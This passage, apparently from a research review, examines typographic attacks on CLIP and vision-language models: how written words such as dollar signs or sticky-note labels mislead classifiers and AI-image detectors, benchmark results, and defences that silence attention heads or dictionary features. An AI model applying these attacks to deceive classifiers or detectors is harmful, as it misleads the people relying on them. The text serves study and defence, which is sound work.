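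The comparison with people is loose, because CLIP's answers don't seem to depend on which colour the task is about. When Arias and colleagues tried several captions on the pictures with coloured backgrounds, captions about the background colour produced almost the same answers as captions about the font colour: 59.6% for the written colour, 38.6% for the background and 1.7% for the ink. CLIP apparently picks the colour name that best fits the whole picture, regardless of the rest of the caption. People in a Stroop test know they should name the ink colour, and they usually do.

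Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether CLIP could recognise ink colour, using ten colour words in ten inks. When the word and the ink conflicted, CLIP identified the word in 97.8% of pictures and the ink in 20.0%. SigLIP-2, a later model that also matches pictures with captions, scored 100% for words and about 5% to 6% for ink. But when the researchers replaced the colour words with scrambled ones such as "GRIV", CLIP identified the ink correctly about 78% of the time. CLIP can therefore recognise the colour of letters, but a readable colour word overrides that information.

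### What a rotation leaves unchanged

To test whether attacks are evidence for single-neuron coding, we can split the attacked picture's vector into two parts. Let o be CLIP's vector for the plain photograph of the dog, before the final scaling to length one. Let t be whatever the dollar signs add to it, so that the vector for the attacked photograph is o + t. For a class whose caption has the vector y, the score is proportional to

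y·(o + t) = y·o + y·t

The final scaling doesn't affect which class wins, so the attack succeeds against "dog" if

(y_bank − y_dog)·t > (y_dog − y_bank)·o

The left-hand side is how much more the dollar signs add to the score for "piggy bank" than to the score for "dog", and the right-hand side is how far "dog" led "piggy bank" in the plain photograph. Rotating the picture and caption vectors together changes none of the scores, just as it doesn't change CLIP's training loss, so the same attacks succeed after the rotation as before.

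Suppose the first coordinate stands for dogs and the second for finance. The captions are y_dog = (1, 0) and y_bank = (0, 1), the photograph is o = (3, 1), and the dollar signs add t = (0, 4). The attacked picture is then (3, 5), which scores 5 for "piggy bank" and 3 for "dog". After a rotation by 45 degrees, the captions are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the attacked picture is (−1.41, 5.66). The dollar signs now add (−2.83, 2.83), which changes both coordinates by the same amount in opposite directions. The scores are still 5 and 3, so the attack works exactly as well even though no single coordinate stands for finance any more.

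The same holds if we rotate the activations of the ReLU layer where Goh and colleagues found their neurons and adjust the matrices that read from it. The ReLU is still a reason to expect concepts to line up with neurons in that layer, but this reason comes from CLIP's architecture, and a successful attack doesn't strengthen it.

A written word can mislead CLIP even if no neuron responds to both the word and the object, as long as the classifier counts both as evidence for the same class. The word and the object don't even have to shift the image vector in the same direction. Suppose pictures of piggy banks add (1, 0) to the image vector, dollar signs add (0, 1), and the vector for the caption "piggy bank" is (0.71, 0.71). Both raise the caption's score by 0.71, although their contributions are at right angles.

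Arias and colleagues sorted CLIP neurons by the Stroop pictures that activated them most. Some responded to a written colour name whatever its ink colour, some responded to a colour wherever it appeared, and a smaller number responded to both the name and the colour. Neurons that respond to writing were most common in the deepest layers. The written word could therefore override the ink colour mainly through neurons that respond only to writing, though the pictures that activate a neuron most are weak evidence of what it does. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the influence of written words in CLIP's transformers to specialised attention heads.

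Teker and colleagues investigated why words have more influence than colours in CLIP's joint embedding. They compared the cosine similarities between pictures with and without each feature, and found that adding different words to coloured pictures made their vectors much less similar than adding different colours to pictures of words did. Rotating the space doesn't change cosines, so this explanation of the bias doesn't depend on a particular set of axes.

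The team also edited the embeddings by subtracting the average vector for one word and adding the average for another. This made the picture more similar to the new word's caption for every pair of words, but the same method worked for only 36.67% of ink colour pairs. The word vectors were about twice as long as the colour vectors, which pointed in similar directions. This result depends on the axes, because the researchers edited only coordinates that responded consistently to a concept, and the architecture leaves the choice of axes arbitrary. They acknowledge that the method may underestimate how well colours can be changed if colour is spread across more coordinates.

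### What the neurons predicted

Goh and colleagues found three working attacks by examining individual neurons, which counts in favour of single-unit coding. If the finance neuron's response to "$$$" had nothing to do with how the classifier recognises piggy banks, there would be no reason to expect dollar signs to make it label other things as piggy banks. Adding dollar signs had this effect in 36.4% of the photographs. The rotation argument doesn't explain this success, because the prediction came from a particular neuron and not from the scores.

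Using neurons to predict which words will mislead CLIP would be more impressive if the words were harder to guess. Someone who knew only that CLIP can read might well have tried "trash" for a waste container or "meow" for a cat. Goh and colleagues don't report how many other words they took from neurons and tried without success. A fair comparison would measure how often words taken from neurons mislead CLIP, and do the same for the words that most strongly activate random directions in the same layer or for words that people guess from the class name.

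An attacker can also find attack words more directly by making pictures of thousands of words, scoring each with the classifier's weights for "piggy bank", and using the word with the highest score. These weights form a direction that combines many neurons. The search would probably find "$$$" or something better, because it ranks words by the score that makes an attack succeed. Neuron 1330 may have led to a good attack word because its axis lies fairly close to that direction.

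OpenAI describes the attack as forcing the finance neuron to fire. But the attacker adds dollar signs to the picture, and these presumably also activate many other neurons, such as those for writing and shopping. Goh and colleagues don't report silencing neuron 1330 and repeating the attack, which would show how much of the effect passes through that neuron. If the success rate fell from 36.4% to almost nothing, while silencing other neurons made little difference, that would be good evidence that the classifier relies on neuron 1330.

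Their most successful neuron-based attack gives a further reason for doubt. The neuron that led them to choose the word "trash" responds to necklaces as well as waste containers. If only this neuron connected the word to the class, "trash" should also have raised the score for "necklace", another ImageNet class. Yet the classifier chose "waste container" for 95.4% of the photographs. Either it gives this neuron much more weight for waste containers than for necklaces, or other neurons that respond to the word account for the difference in scores.

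### How vulnerable current models are

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested 99 CLIP-type models on *SCAM*, a collection of 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes. Nine people made the photographs, writing a word unrelated to the object on each note. Each model chose between the object's name and the written word by picking the one whose vector had the higher cosine similarity with the picture's vector. As a control, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note. Accuracy was on average about 26 percentage points lower with the handwriting than without it, and about 36 points lower when the researchers added the same words digitally.

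They also tested vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions about pictures. They gave these models the two choices in a multiple-choice question.

| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, handwriting visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| OpenAI CLIP, large transformer (ViT-L/14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, base transformer (ViT-B/16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
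| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. OpenAI's two CLIP models picked the written word about twice as often as the object, and did much worse than most other models of the same type. Training data seems to be one reason, since one transformer design scored from 68% to 92% on the handwritten notes depending on the data. Model size made no clear difference among the CLIP-type models.

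OpenAI's ResNets averaged 35.8% with the handwriting visible, and its transformers averaged 43.6%. Both kinds are highly vulnerable, although only the ResNets compute the image vector from a layer whose axes are special by design. We would expect this if attacks don't depend on the axes, but the two designs also differ in many other ways.

The LLaVA models in the table use the same OpenAI transformer as their image encoder. On its own, that encoder chose the object for only 33.9% of the pictures, yet the largest LLaVA model was right 84.9% of the time. The written word therefore can't have erased the object part o from everything the encoder computes, and a better language model can use it. LLaVA may also do better because models of this type usually use the vectors for all the patches of a picture, not just the final image vector.

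CLIP models that other groups have trained on public data are also easy to mislead. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, all transformers, on four collections of pictures with misleading words added. Without any defence, the models answered with the written word for 31% to 53% of the pictures, depending on the model and the collection.

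Many vision-language models do badly when the question is harder. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) asked models which of four objects appears in a photograph. The attack added the name of one of the three wrong answers to the photograph. Six open models scored 92% to 97% on the original photographs and 51% to 74% on the attacked ones. Liu and colleagues ran the same test on newer models. Qwen3-VL scored 63% to 70% depending on its size, InternVL3.5 scored 53% or 58%, and Gemma 3 scored 44% or 48%.

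Words close in meaning to the correct answer lowered accuracy the most. Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.5% when the added word named something quite different from the object, but 58.0% when it named something similar, such as "fire hydrant" for a traffic sign. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on superficial links between text and objects. The inequality above suggests a simpler explanation. If two objects look alike, the correct answer starts with only a small lead, so a word needs to add less to overturn it.

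The meaning of the added word matters more than its appearance. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested two vision-language models on 600 pictures with misleading words added. The words reduced the models' average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the word, or changing its font or contrast, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Deleting the word, or replacing it with nonsense or a vaguer word, raised accuracy to 86.6%.

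Misleading text can still change commercial models' answers, despite GPT-4o's high score on *SCAM*. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) added a label with the wrong answer to pictures and asked models whether the pictures were real or AI-generated. The label changed GPT-5.4's answer for 19% to 51% of the pictures that the model had classified correctly without it, and Claude Sonnet 5's for 30% to 61%, depending on the collection and on which answer was wrong. Two random words changed only 1% to 9% of the answers. Even without a label, the two models recognised only 33% to 54% of the AI-generated pictures, so they often had little visual evidence against the written claim.

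## Where CLIP reads words and whether the effect can be removed

No published experiment seems to have silenced a named neuron in a ResNet version of CLIP and measured how often typographic attacks then succeed. Researchers have instead removed the influence of written words from CLIP's final embedding, from its attention heads and from directions learned by separate small networks. These experiments test single-neuron coding only indirectly, because they all used vision transformers, whereas Goh and colleagues found their neurons in ResNets.

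### Removing spelling from the embedding

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) first tested whether CLIP's image encoder treats a written word like the thing it names. Using only the image encoder, they matched ImageNet photographs with pictures of the printed class names. The encoder picked the right name for 10.58% of photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing and 56.72% when the text encoder supplied the names. The embeddings of a printed word and a photograph of its subject therefore have something in common, but not much. The encoder could also read random strings of letters, matching 61.77% of them to the right string among 20,000 candidates, compared with 76.38% for real words. Random strings have no meaning, so part of CLIP's reading must work on letters alone.

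The team then looked for a projection that would remove the reading ability. They trained a matrix W that reduces the embedding from 512 numbers to 256. Each training example started from a photograph and its class name. To these they added an unrelated word, both as text and as a picture, and a copy of the photograph with that word typed on it. The loss was

L = L_keep − L_read + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

L_keep is CLIP's usual matching loss for pairs whose embeddings should stay close, such as the photograph with and without the typed word. L_read is the same loss for pairs whose embeddings should be separated, such as the photograph with the typed word and the word itself. The last term keeps the directions in W perpendicular and of equal length, so that training selects part of the embedding without distorting it. Without this term, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell to 12.89%.

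The team tested the projection on 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes attached. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them before the projection and 77.2% after it, although all the training examples had digitally typed words. The projection also removed nearly all of CLIP's ability to match a picture of a real word to the word, with accuracy falling from 76.27% to 1.39%. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell from 56.72% to 50.37%.

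The opposite projection, trained to keep the spelling and discard the rest, worked best with only 64 dimensions. It matched 91.89% of word pictures correctly, more than the full embedding did. Spelling therefore takes up a fairly small subspace of CLIP's output. But each of the 64 directions is a weighted combination of all 512 coordinates, which are themselves arbitrary. When W kept all 512 dimensions, it could do little more than rotate the embedding, and the scores barely changed. Projecting the output also can't show which part of the network added the spelling information.

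### From the patches to the class token

In *Dyslexify* (ICLR 2026), Lorenz Hufe and other researchers studied the encoder's layers. They typed wrong class names on pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and ran the pictures through five CLIP transformers of different sizes. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, the vector that becomes the model's output. One probe had to identify the object and the other the typed word.

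The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly through the first half of each model and then improved sharply, to over 99% at the last layer. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP layers tended to lower it. A transformer's neurons are in its MLPs, so neurons acting on the class token don't appear to put the word there. This is only weak evidence against a role for neurons, because an MLP may rewrite the word in a form that is harder for a linear probe to detect, and neurons also act on the patches, which the probes didn't use.

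To find the attention heads responsible, the team added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they calculated what share of the class token's attention to patches went to the patches with writing. If a head gives all the patches a total weight of 0.6, and the patches with writing receive 0.45, its share is 75%. A few heads had a share more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the second half of the model, and the word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers that contain them.

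In the smallest model, head 5 of layer 6 had the highest share. In this head, the class token attended more to the image patches, and less to itself, when a picture contained words. Some ordinary ImageNet pictures had the same effect, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. The head's attention detected typed text with an area under the curve of 0.887. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used the same measure for the Jennifer Aniston cell. This is good evidence that a single component of CLIP is selective, but the component is an attention head rather than a neuron, and it responds to writing in general.

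### Silencing the heads

The researchers went down this ranking and silenced heads by zeroing what they add to the class token but not what they add to the patches. They kept a head silenced if this improved accuracy on the pictures with typed words. They stopped when accuracy on clean pictures would have dropped by a full percentage point, or when silencing ten heads in a row had not helped. As a comparison, they used a text detector to find the typed words and blurred them.

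| Model | Heads silenced | Typed words, original model | Typed words, heads silenced | Typed words, text blurred | Clean pictures, before and after silencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4%, 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8%, 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7%, 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2%, 82.6% |
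| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1%, 84.7% |

Silencing at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.1 points and lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures by less than one point. The largest loss on other collections was 1.74 points, for recognising types of aircraft. The defence also worked in a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. Typed labels had reduced its accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and silencing heads raised it to 81.4%.

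Blurring worked better than silencing heads for every model. If we treat blurring as a rough ceiling, silencing heads recovered 92% of the possible gain in the smallest model but only 67% in ViT-G. Either the written word also acts through other components, or the limit on clean accuracy ended the search too soon. The altered models can still read to some extent. In a test of matching a picture of a word to a list of candidates, their accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 30 points, including a fall from 55.5% to 25.0% in the smallest model.

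A second intervention adjusted the same heads gradually. The team fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value α and shared the remaining 1 − α among the patches in their original proportions. At α = 1 the heads pass nothing from the patches to the class token, and at α = 0 they pass as much as possible. Raising α made the model less likely to predict the typed word, and lowering it strengthened the attack. The second result is more convincing because silencing a component might stop an attack merely by damaging the model, but damage would be unlikely to help it read.

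### Word heads and object heads

A head's attention shows which patches it draws on, but not what information it takes from them. A head might attend to writing because of its sharp edges. To examine this information, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, also used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. Such dictionaries usually cover a whole layer, but here each head had its own encoder, so each dictionary feature belonged to one head. A shared decoder predicted what the whole attention layer adds to the residual stream.

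The researchers scored the features in two ways. For the first score, they collected the pictures that activate a feature and averaged the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures look alike, while a feature for letter shapes scores low because its pictures may share only similar writing, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

The second score measures how much a feature depends on the patches that contain text. Let a_j be the class token's attention to patch j, g_j the strength of the feature in that patch, and b = Σ_j a_j g_j the strength that reaches the class token. A slight increase in the attention score of patch j then changes b at the rate

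a_j (g_j − b)

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch with writing, where the feature has strength 4, and a patch of sky, where it has strength 0. Then b is 2, the writing gets an attribution of 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1, and the sky gets −1. The score is the share of the positive attribution that goes to patches with writing, adjusted for the number of patches.

When the team averaged the two scores over each head's features, they found a strong negative correlation in the late layers, so heads whose features depended more on writing tended to have less similar pictures. The two scores use quite different information, which makes their agreement reassuring. Liu and colleagues describe most heads' dictionaries as overwhelmingly word features or overwhelmingly object features. However, their method selects only the most extreme word heads and leaves the intermediate ones unclassified,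 so there may be a continuum between the two kinds.

Setting α to 1 in the selected heads raised average accuracy across five models from 55.1% to about 70% on RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 pictures with misleading notes. Average gains on the four attack collections ranged from 15 to 37 points, depending on the collection and the score used. The largest gain for a single model on one collection was 46.9 points. Average accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most one point, but the largest model lost 2.9 points in one version. That drop shrank to 0.4 points when the team silenced a head only for pictures that made its output unusually large.

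In July 2026, four months earlier, Liu and colleagues had found word heads without learning a dictionary. They drew random directions in each head's output space, 16 for every dimension, and averaged the same text attribution over them. Silencing the heads with the highest averages raised accuracy on RTA-100 from the same 55.1% to 71.7%, slightly higher than with the dictionaries. Word heads can therefore be found without finding the right directions inside them. Text in an image seems to affect so much of a word head's output that random directions pick it up.

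A few heads can account for much of the effect. In the July study, silencing four heads in ViT-H raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%, and silencing 15 raised it to 76.3%. Silencing 24 gave no further improvement.

### How precise the interventions are

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed dictionary features instead of heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on the residual stream after the last layer of a small CLIP transformer. They selected features that were much more active when a picture had a typed word on it, plus others with similar directions, and set all 495 (about 1% of the dictionary) to zero.

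Four of the interventions have results on the 180 photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues collected.

| What the intervention removes | Object accuracy before | Object accuracy after | Effect on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the embedding's dimensions (Materzyńska and colleagues) | 49.4% | 77.2% | 6.4 points lower (ImageNet) |
| 495 dictionary features (Joseph and colleagues) | 54% | 79% | 0.7 points lower (ImageNet) |
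| 8 heads (*Dyslexify*, ViT-B) | 53.9% | 85.0% | 0.6 points higher (ImageNet-100) |
| Heads found with random directions (Liu and colleagues, ViT-B/16) | 52.2% | 88.3% | Less than 1 point lower (ImageNet-100) |

With only 180 photographs, chance could shift each accuracy figure by about six points either way, and the models differ slightly. The two head interventions look somewhat better than the dictionary features, and the projection clearly harms ordinary recognition the most.

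All of these interventions are broader than a test of one neuron. The residual stream that the dictionary describes has only 768 dimensions, so 495 directions could cover much of it, though only some of them are active for any given picture. The eight heads could cover a similar share, since each can write to 64 dimensions, or 512 in total. Silencing one neuron in a transformer would remove a single direction from the MLP's output.

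Joseph and colleagues compared dictionary features with what they call neurons, which are single coordinates of the residual stream, but not for typographic attacks. In one task, they tried to stop hair colour from influencing how CLIP classified the gender of celebrities. Removing features raised accuracy for the group CLIP classified least accurately from 77.8% to 81.1%, while removing coordinates raised it to 78.9% at best. These coordinates don't pass through a nonlinearity of their own, so they are a poor substitute for neurons.

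Stopping an attack also doesn't by itself show where the written word acts. Joseph and colleagues tested an earlier defence called Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token before the class name in each caption and leaves the image encoder untouched. It raised accuracy on the same photographs from 54% to 83%. Changing the captions can therefore defeat an attack without changing what the word contributes to the image vector. Interventions inside the image encoder are better evidence of where the word acts, especially when silencing randomly chosen components has no such effect.

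### Earlier layers and a few unusual neurons

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, included such a control. They treated a CLIP transformer as a network of connections between heads and MLP blocks, and looked for the connections that carry each of 13 attack words. To do this, they compared pictures with and without the typed word and discarded every connection that made little difference to the model's preference for the word. For each remaining component they calculated v, the average change that the word caused in its output. While the model processed new pictures, they subtracted the part of the output h that pointed along v:

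h − α · max(0, h·v / ‖v‖²) · v

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. With large text, the attack success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on the same number of random connections did not give this result. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, so the attack still did some damage even though the model rarely chose the typed word.

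The intervention also worked when the team limited it to early layers. This seems to conflict with the sharp rise that *Dyslexify* reports in the second half of the layers, but that study probed only the class token. Early layers may recognise the letters within the patches, and later heads may then carry the result to the class token. If so, intervening at either stage would stop the attack.

Results from vision-language models fit this explanation. In their July study, Liu and colleagues silenced word heads in the image encoders of seven such models, this time for all the patches too. Average accuracy on questions that require ignoring written words rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points, far less than in CLIP itself. These models pass the vectors of all patches to a language model, and the team silenced heads only in the last fifth of each encoder. By then, the patch vectors may already encode the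 word.

In one experiment, changing a few neurons stopped typographic attacks, but those neurons don't represent words. In many vision transformers, some patches of plain background have extremely large vectors, which lose the information about their own patch and store information about the whole picture. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced these vectors in a CLIP transformer to a small set of neurons, which they call register neurons. They could move the large vectors around the picture by making these neurons highly active at chosen patches and inactive elsewhere.

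Moving the large vectors onto the written word improved robustness to typographic attacks by 43 percentage points. This is much like blurring the word, but it happens inside the network and requires knowing where the word is. Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, even though their activity is unrelated to any subject in the picture. A model can therefore depend heavily on neurons that aren't selective for a concept.

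### What head-level results mean for neurons

The architecture makes the division between attention heads special, as it does for ReLU neurons. Each head has its own attention weights, so mixing the contents of two heads generally changes what the network computes. Within a head, however, no nonlinearity acts on individual coordinates, and the matrices on either side can absorb a rotation. A word head is therefore a special subspace of about 64 dimensions whose axes are arbitrary. Finding that words act through such heads is good evidence against a code spread evenly over the whole network, but it is not evidence that concepts lie along neuron axes.

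This is not evidence against word neurons either. *Dyslexify* and both studies by Liu and colleagues searched only among attention heads, and Żukowska and colleagues treated each MLP as a single block. Gandelsman and colleagues found that neurons also act through later attention layers, so a neuron could recognise "pizza" in the patches and a later head could carry its contribution to the class token. Silencing that head would stop the attack without testing the neuron.

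Neurons may matter more in the ResNets. These have a single attention layer at the end, so the channels before it must do all the recognising and combining of letters. In the closest experiment, Bu and Gandelsman averaged out many neurons at once, but they measured ordinary ImageNet accuracy and did not report any typographic attacks.

Their formula for the image vector would make the missing test fairly easy. Because the vector is a sum of contributions from individual neurons, the change t that a written word causes is also a sum, t = Σ_n t_n, apart from the final scaling. For the attack that turns a dog into a piggy bank, neuron n's share of the effect is

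(y_bank − y_dog)·t_n / (y_bank − y_dog)·t

The attack would depend mostly on the finance neuron if that neuron had a share of 60% and no other neuron had more than 2%, but only slightly if the effect were spread over hundreds of neurons with shares of well under 1% each. Grouping the same contributions by pooling head instead of by neuron would show whether a few heads account for more of the effect than a few neurons do.

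## Whether neuron axes carry concepts better than other directions

Testing whether concepts are easier to find along neuron axes than along other directions requires comparing the two, because silencing a neuron would show only whether CLIP relies on it. Goh and colleagues reported just their impression that neurons made more sense than random directions. Researchers have made the comparison properly in other image networks. In layers with a ReLU, neurons are clearly easier to interpret than random directions, but directions found by a search algorithm seem easier to interpret than neurons.

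### Top pictures along random directions

Doubts about single neurons are older than CLIP. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the held-out pictures x with the highest value of

φ(x)·v

where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations and v is a direction. If v has a single non-zero entry, the result is an ordinary gallery of one neuron's top pictures. They compared such galleries with galleries for random choices of v, first in a small network that reads handwritten digits and then in AlexNet. In the digit network, the top pictures for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The AlexNet galleries also looked equally coherent for neurons and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the whole space of activations, and that the neuron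 axes are no better than a random set of axes for examining it.

They judged the galleries by eye and gave no ratings or counts. They also acknowledged that the pictures with the highest activations don't explain how the network responds to the rest. Bolukbasi and colleagues later used blind annotators and also found neuron axes no better than other directions in BERT, though they tested a part of the network where the axes are arbitrary.

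### Rotating a layer step by step

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used labelled pictures instead of looking at galleries. They combined several collections in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, materials and textures. For each neuron k, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the pictures. They then compared the region M_k above the threshold with the region L_c that shows concept c:

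IoU(k, c) = |M_k ∩ L_c| / |M_k ∪ L_c|

This "intersection over union" is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this value is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten dog detectors count once.

A score of 0.04 requires little overlap. If a concept covers 1% of the total picture area and the neuron's region covers 0.5%, the neuron passes when the two overlap on about 0.06% of the area. Less than an eighth of the neuron's region then has to show the concept. This is still more than ten times the 0.005% overlap expected by chance, but a "detector" that passes may also respond to plenty of other things. The comparison between neurons and other directions is still fair, because both have to pass the same threshold.

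Bau and colleagues applied the test to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They then drew a random rotation matrix Q, replaced the layer's activations f(x) with Qf(x), and counted the unique detectors again. The rotated axes had 80% fewer than the neurons. They also tried partial rotations Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the axes unchanged and α = 1 rotates them fully. The number of detectors fell as α increased. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets. The number of detectors fell in both, and it fell more in the one that started with more.

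A rotation doesn't remove any information, because the next layer can reverse it. The follow-up also tested whether a network can learn to use rotated activity directly. The researchers froze the lower layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose to 51.7% with rotated activity and 51.9% with the original activity. A layer can therefore support classification about as well with few concept detectors as with many.

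The damage to the detectors makes sense if concepts lie near the neuron axes. A random direction in a layer of 256 neurons typically gives each neuron a weight of about 1/√256, or 1/16, with a random sign. If one neuron responds to beds, the random direction includes about 1/16 of that response, mixed with similarly weighted responses from the other 255 neurons. In CLIP's layer of about 2,560 neurons, the typical weight would be about 1/51.

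### Why the early results disagree

The follow-up shows the best neuron and the best rotated direction for each of five concepts. For most concepts, the neuron matched better in both its top pictures and its overlap score. For heads, the rotated direction's top pictures looked highly consistent, but its overlap score over the whole collection was lower than the neuron's. Someone who saw only the top pictures for heads would have agreed with Szegedy and colleagues.

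A likely reason is that similar pictures produce similar activity across the whole layer, and so have similar values along any direction. If a picture of a white dog has the highest value along some random direction, other pictures of white dogs will probably rank just below it. Unrelated pictures appear further down the ranking. A coherent set of top-ranked pictures may therefore show only that the layer puts similar pictures close together, and rotating the axes doesn't change the distances between them.

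*Network Dissection* can count only concepts that have a label, so it misses any direction, neuron or not, with a consistent theme that nobody labelled. The labels it does give are reasonable, since human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the AlexNet layer as good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. Missing labels would explain the 80% drop only if rotated directions had far more unlabelled themes than neurons do, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

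### Removing the ReLU

If the ReLU causes concepts to align with neurons, removing it should also remove the neurons' advantage over random directions. Godfrey and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, ran the rotation test on three networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In a normal ResNet-50, the number of detectors fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU that normally follows the addition at the end of each block, the number of detectors at the end of the blocks stayed the same. In a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also lacks an activation function at this point, the number rose.

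The comparison between the two ResNets is the best evidence that the ReLU causes the alignment, because their designs differ only in the ReLU. The networks without the ReLU also had far fewer detectors overall, so removing it did more than move the same detectors to other directions. The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain, since arbitrary axes should be no better or worse than random directions. Bird points out that activity can concentrate away from a special axis as well as around it, which might make neurons slightly worse than random directions in some layers.

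On this evidence, neurons should carry concepts better than random directions in CLIP's ResNets, which keep this ReLU. In the residual stream of its transformers, which has no ReLU, single coordinates should do about as well as random directions. Nobody appears to have published a rotation test on CLIP, although *Network Dissection* would work on its ResNets without changes. The closest result is again in the follow-up, in which researchers trained a small ResNet together with a language network to write captions. They found many object detectors in the ResNet's last convolutional layer, so learning from captions can produce such detectors, but they don't report rotating that layer.

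### Axes that separate networks share

Another way to test whether axes are special needs no labels. If the axes are arbitrary, two networks that learn separately may represent the same things, but their individual neurons should have no particular resemblance. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, measure the resemblance by finding the best partners for each neuron. Let x_i be the responses of neuron i in one network to a set of test pictures, and y_j the responses of neuron j in the other, both centred and scaled to length one. Then x_i·y_j is the correlation between the two neurons, and the score is

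s = max_P Σ_ij P_ij (x_i·y_j)

P specifies how strongly each neuron in one network is matched with each neuron in the other. If the networks have the same number of neurons, the best P pairs the neurons one to one, and s is the average correlation between partners. If the numbers differ, P can split a neuron's match among several partners.

If two networks each have two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and each neuron has an exact match in the other network, the score is 1. Rotating one network's axes by 45 degrees turns its neurons into equal mixtures of the original two, and the score drops to 0.71. If the original axes were arbitrary, a random rotation would not change the score on average.

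Like Bau and colleagues, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated the activity of one network, and the score fell steadily. This happened in both early and late layers of convolutional networks, whether the two networks differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training pictures. Neurons therefore resemble each other across networks more than expected by chance. But Khosla and Williams add that most of these neurons don't appear to mean anything to people, so an axis can be special without carrying a recognisable concept.

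The match between neurons in different networks is far from complete. Godfrey and colleagues connected the lower layers of one small network to the upper layers of another through an adapter. When the adapter could mix neurons freely, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy was clearly lower, though still within 10% of the originals at all but one layer. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that separately trained networks seem to differ only in the order of their neurons on one common measure, but that this agreement disappears when neurons are compared one by one. The paper argues that this is a reason to doubt that the basis is privileged.

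Brains seem to have preferred axes too. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that these axes align between people, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brain systems and networks that process the same kind of input. They also found that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage than other axes. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

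Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether privileged axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 networks to classify small pictures, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. At every layer they tested, the networks that matched the reference were more accurate than those that avoided it, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. But their measure of alignment depends on what the whole layer represents as well as on individual neurons. A network can avoid a match by representing less useful information, which would lower its accuracy whatever its axes. A cleaner experiment would keep the distances between the network's representations of the pictures the same and change only the axes.

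### Directions found by clustering

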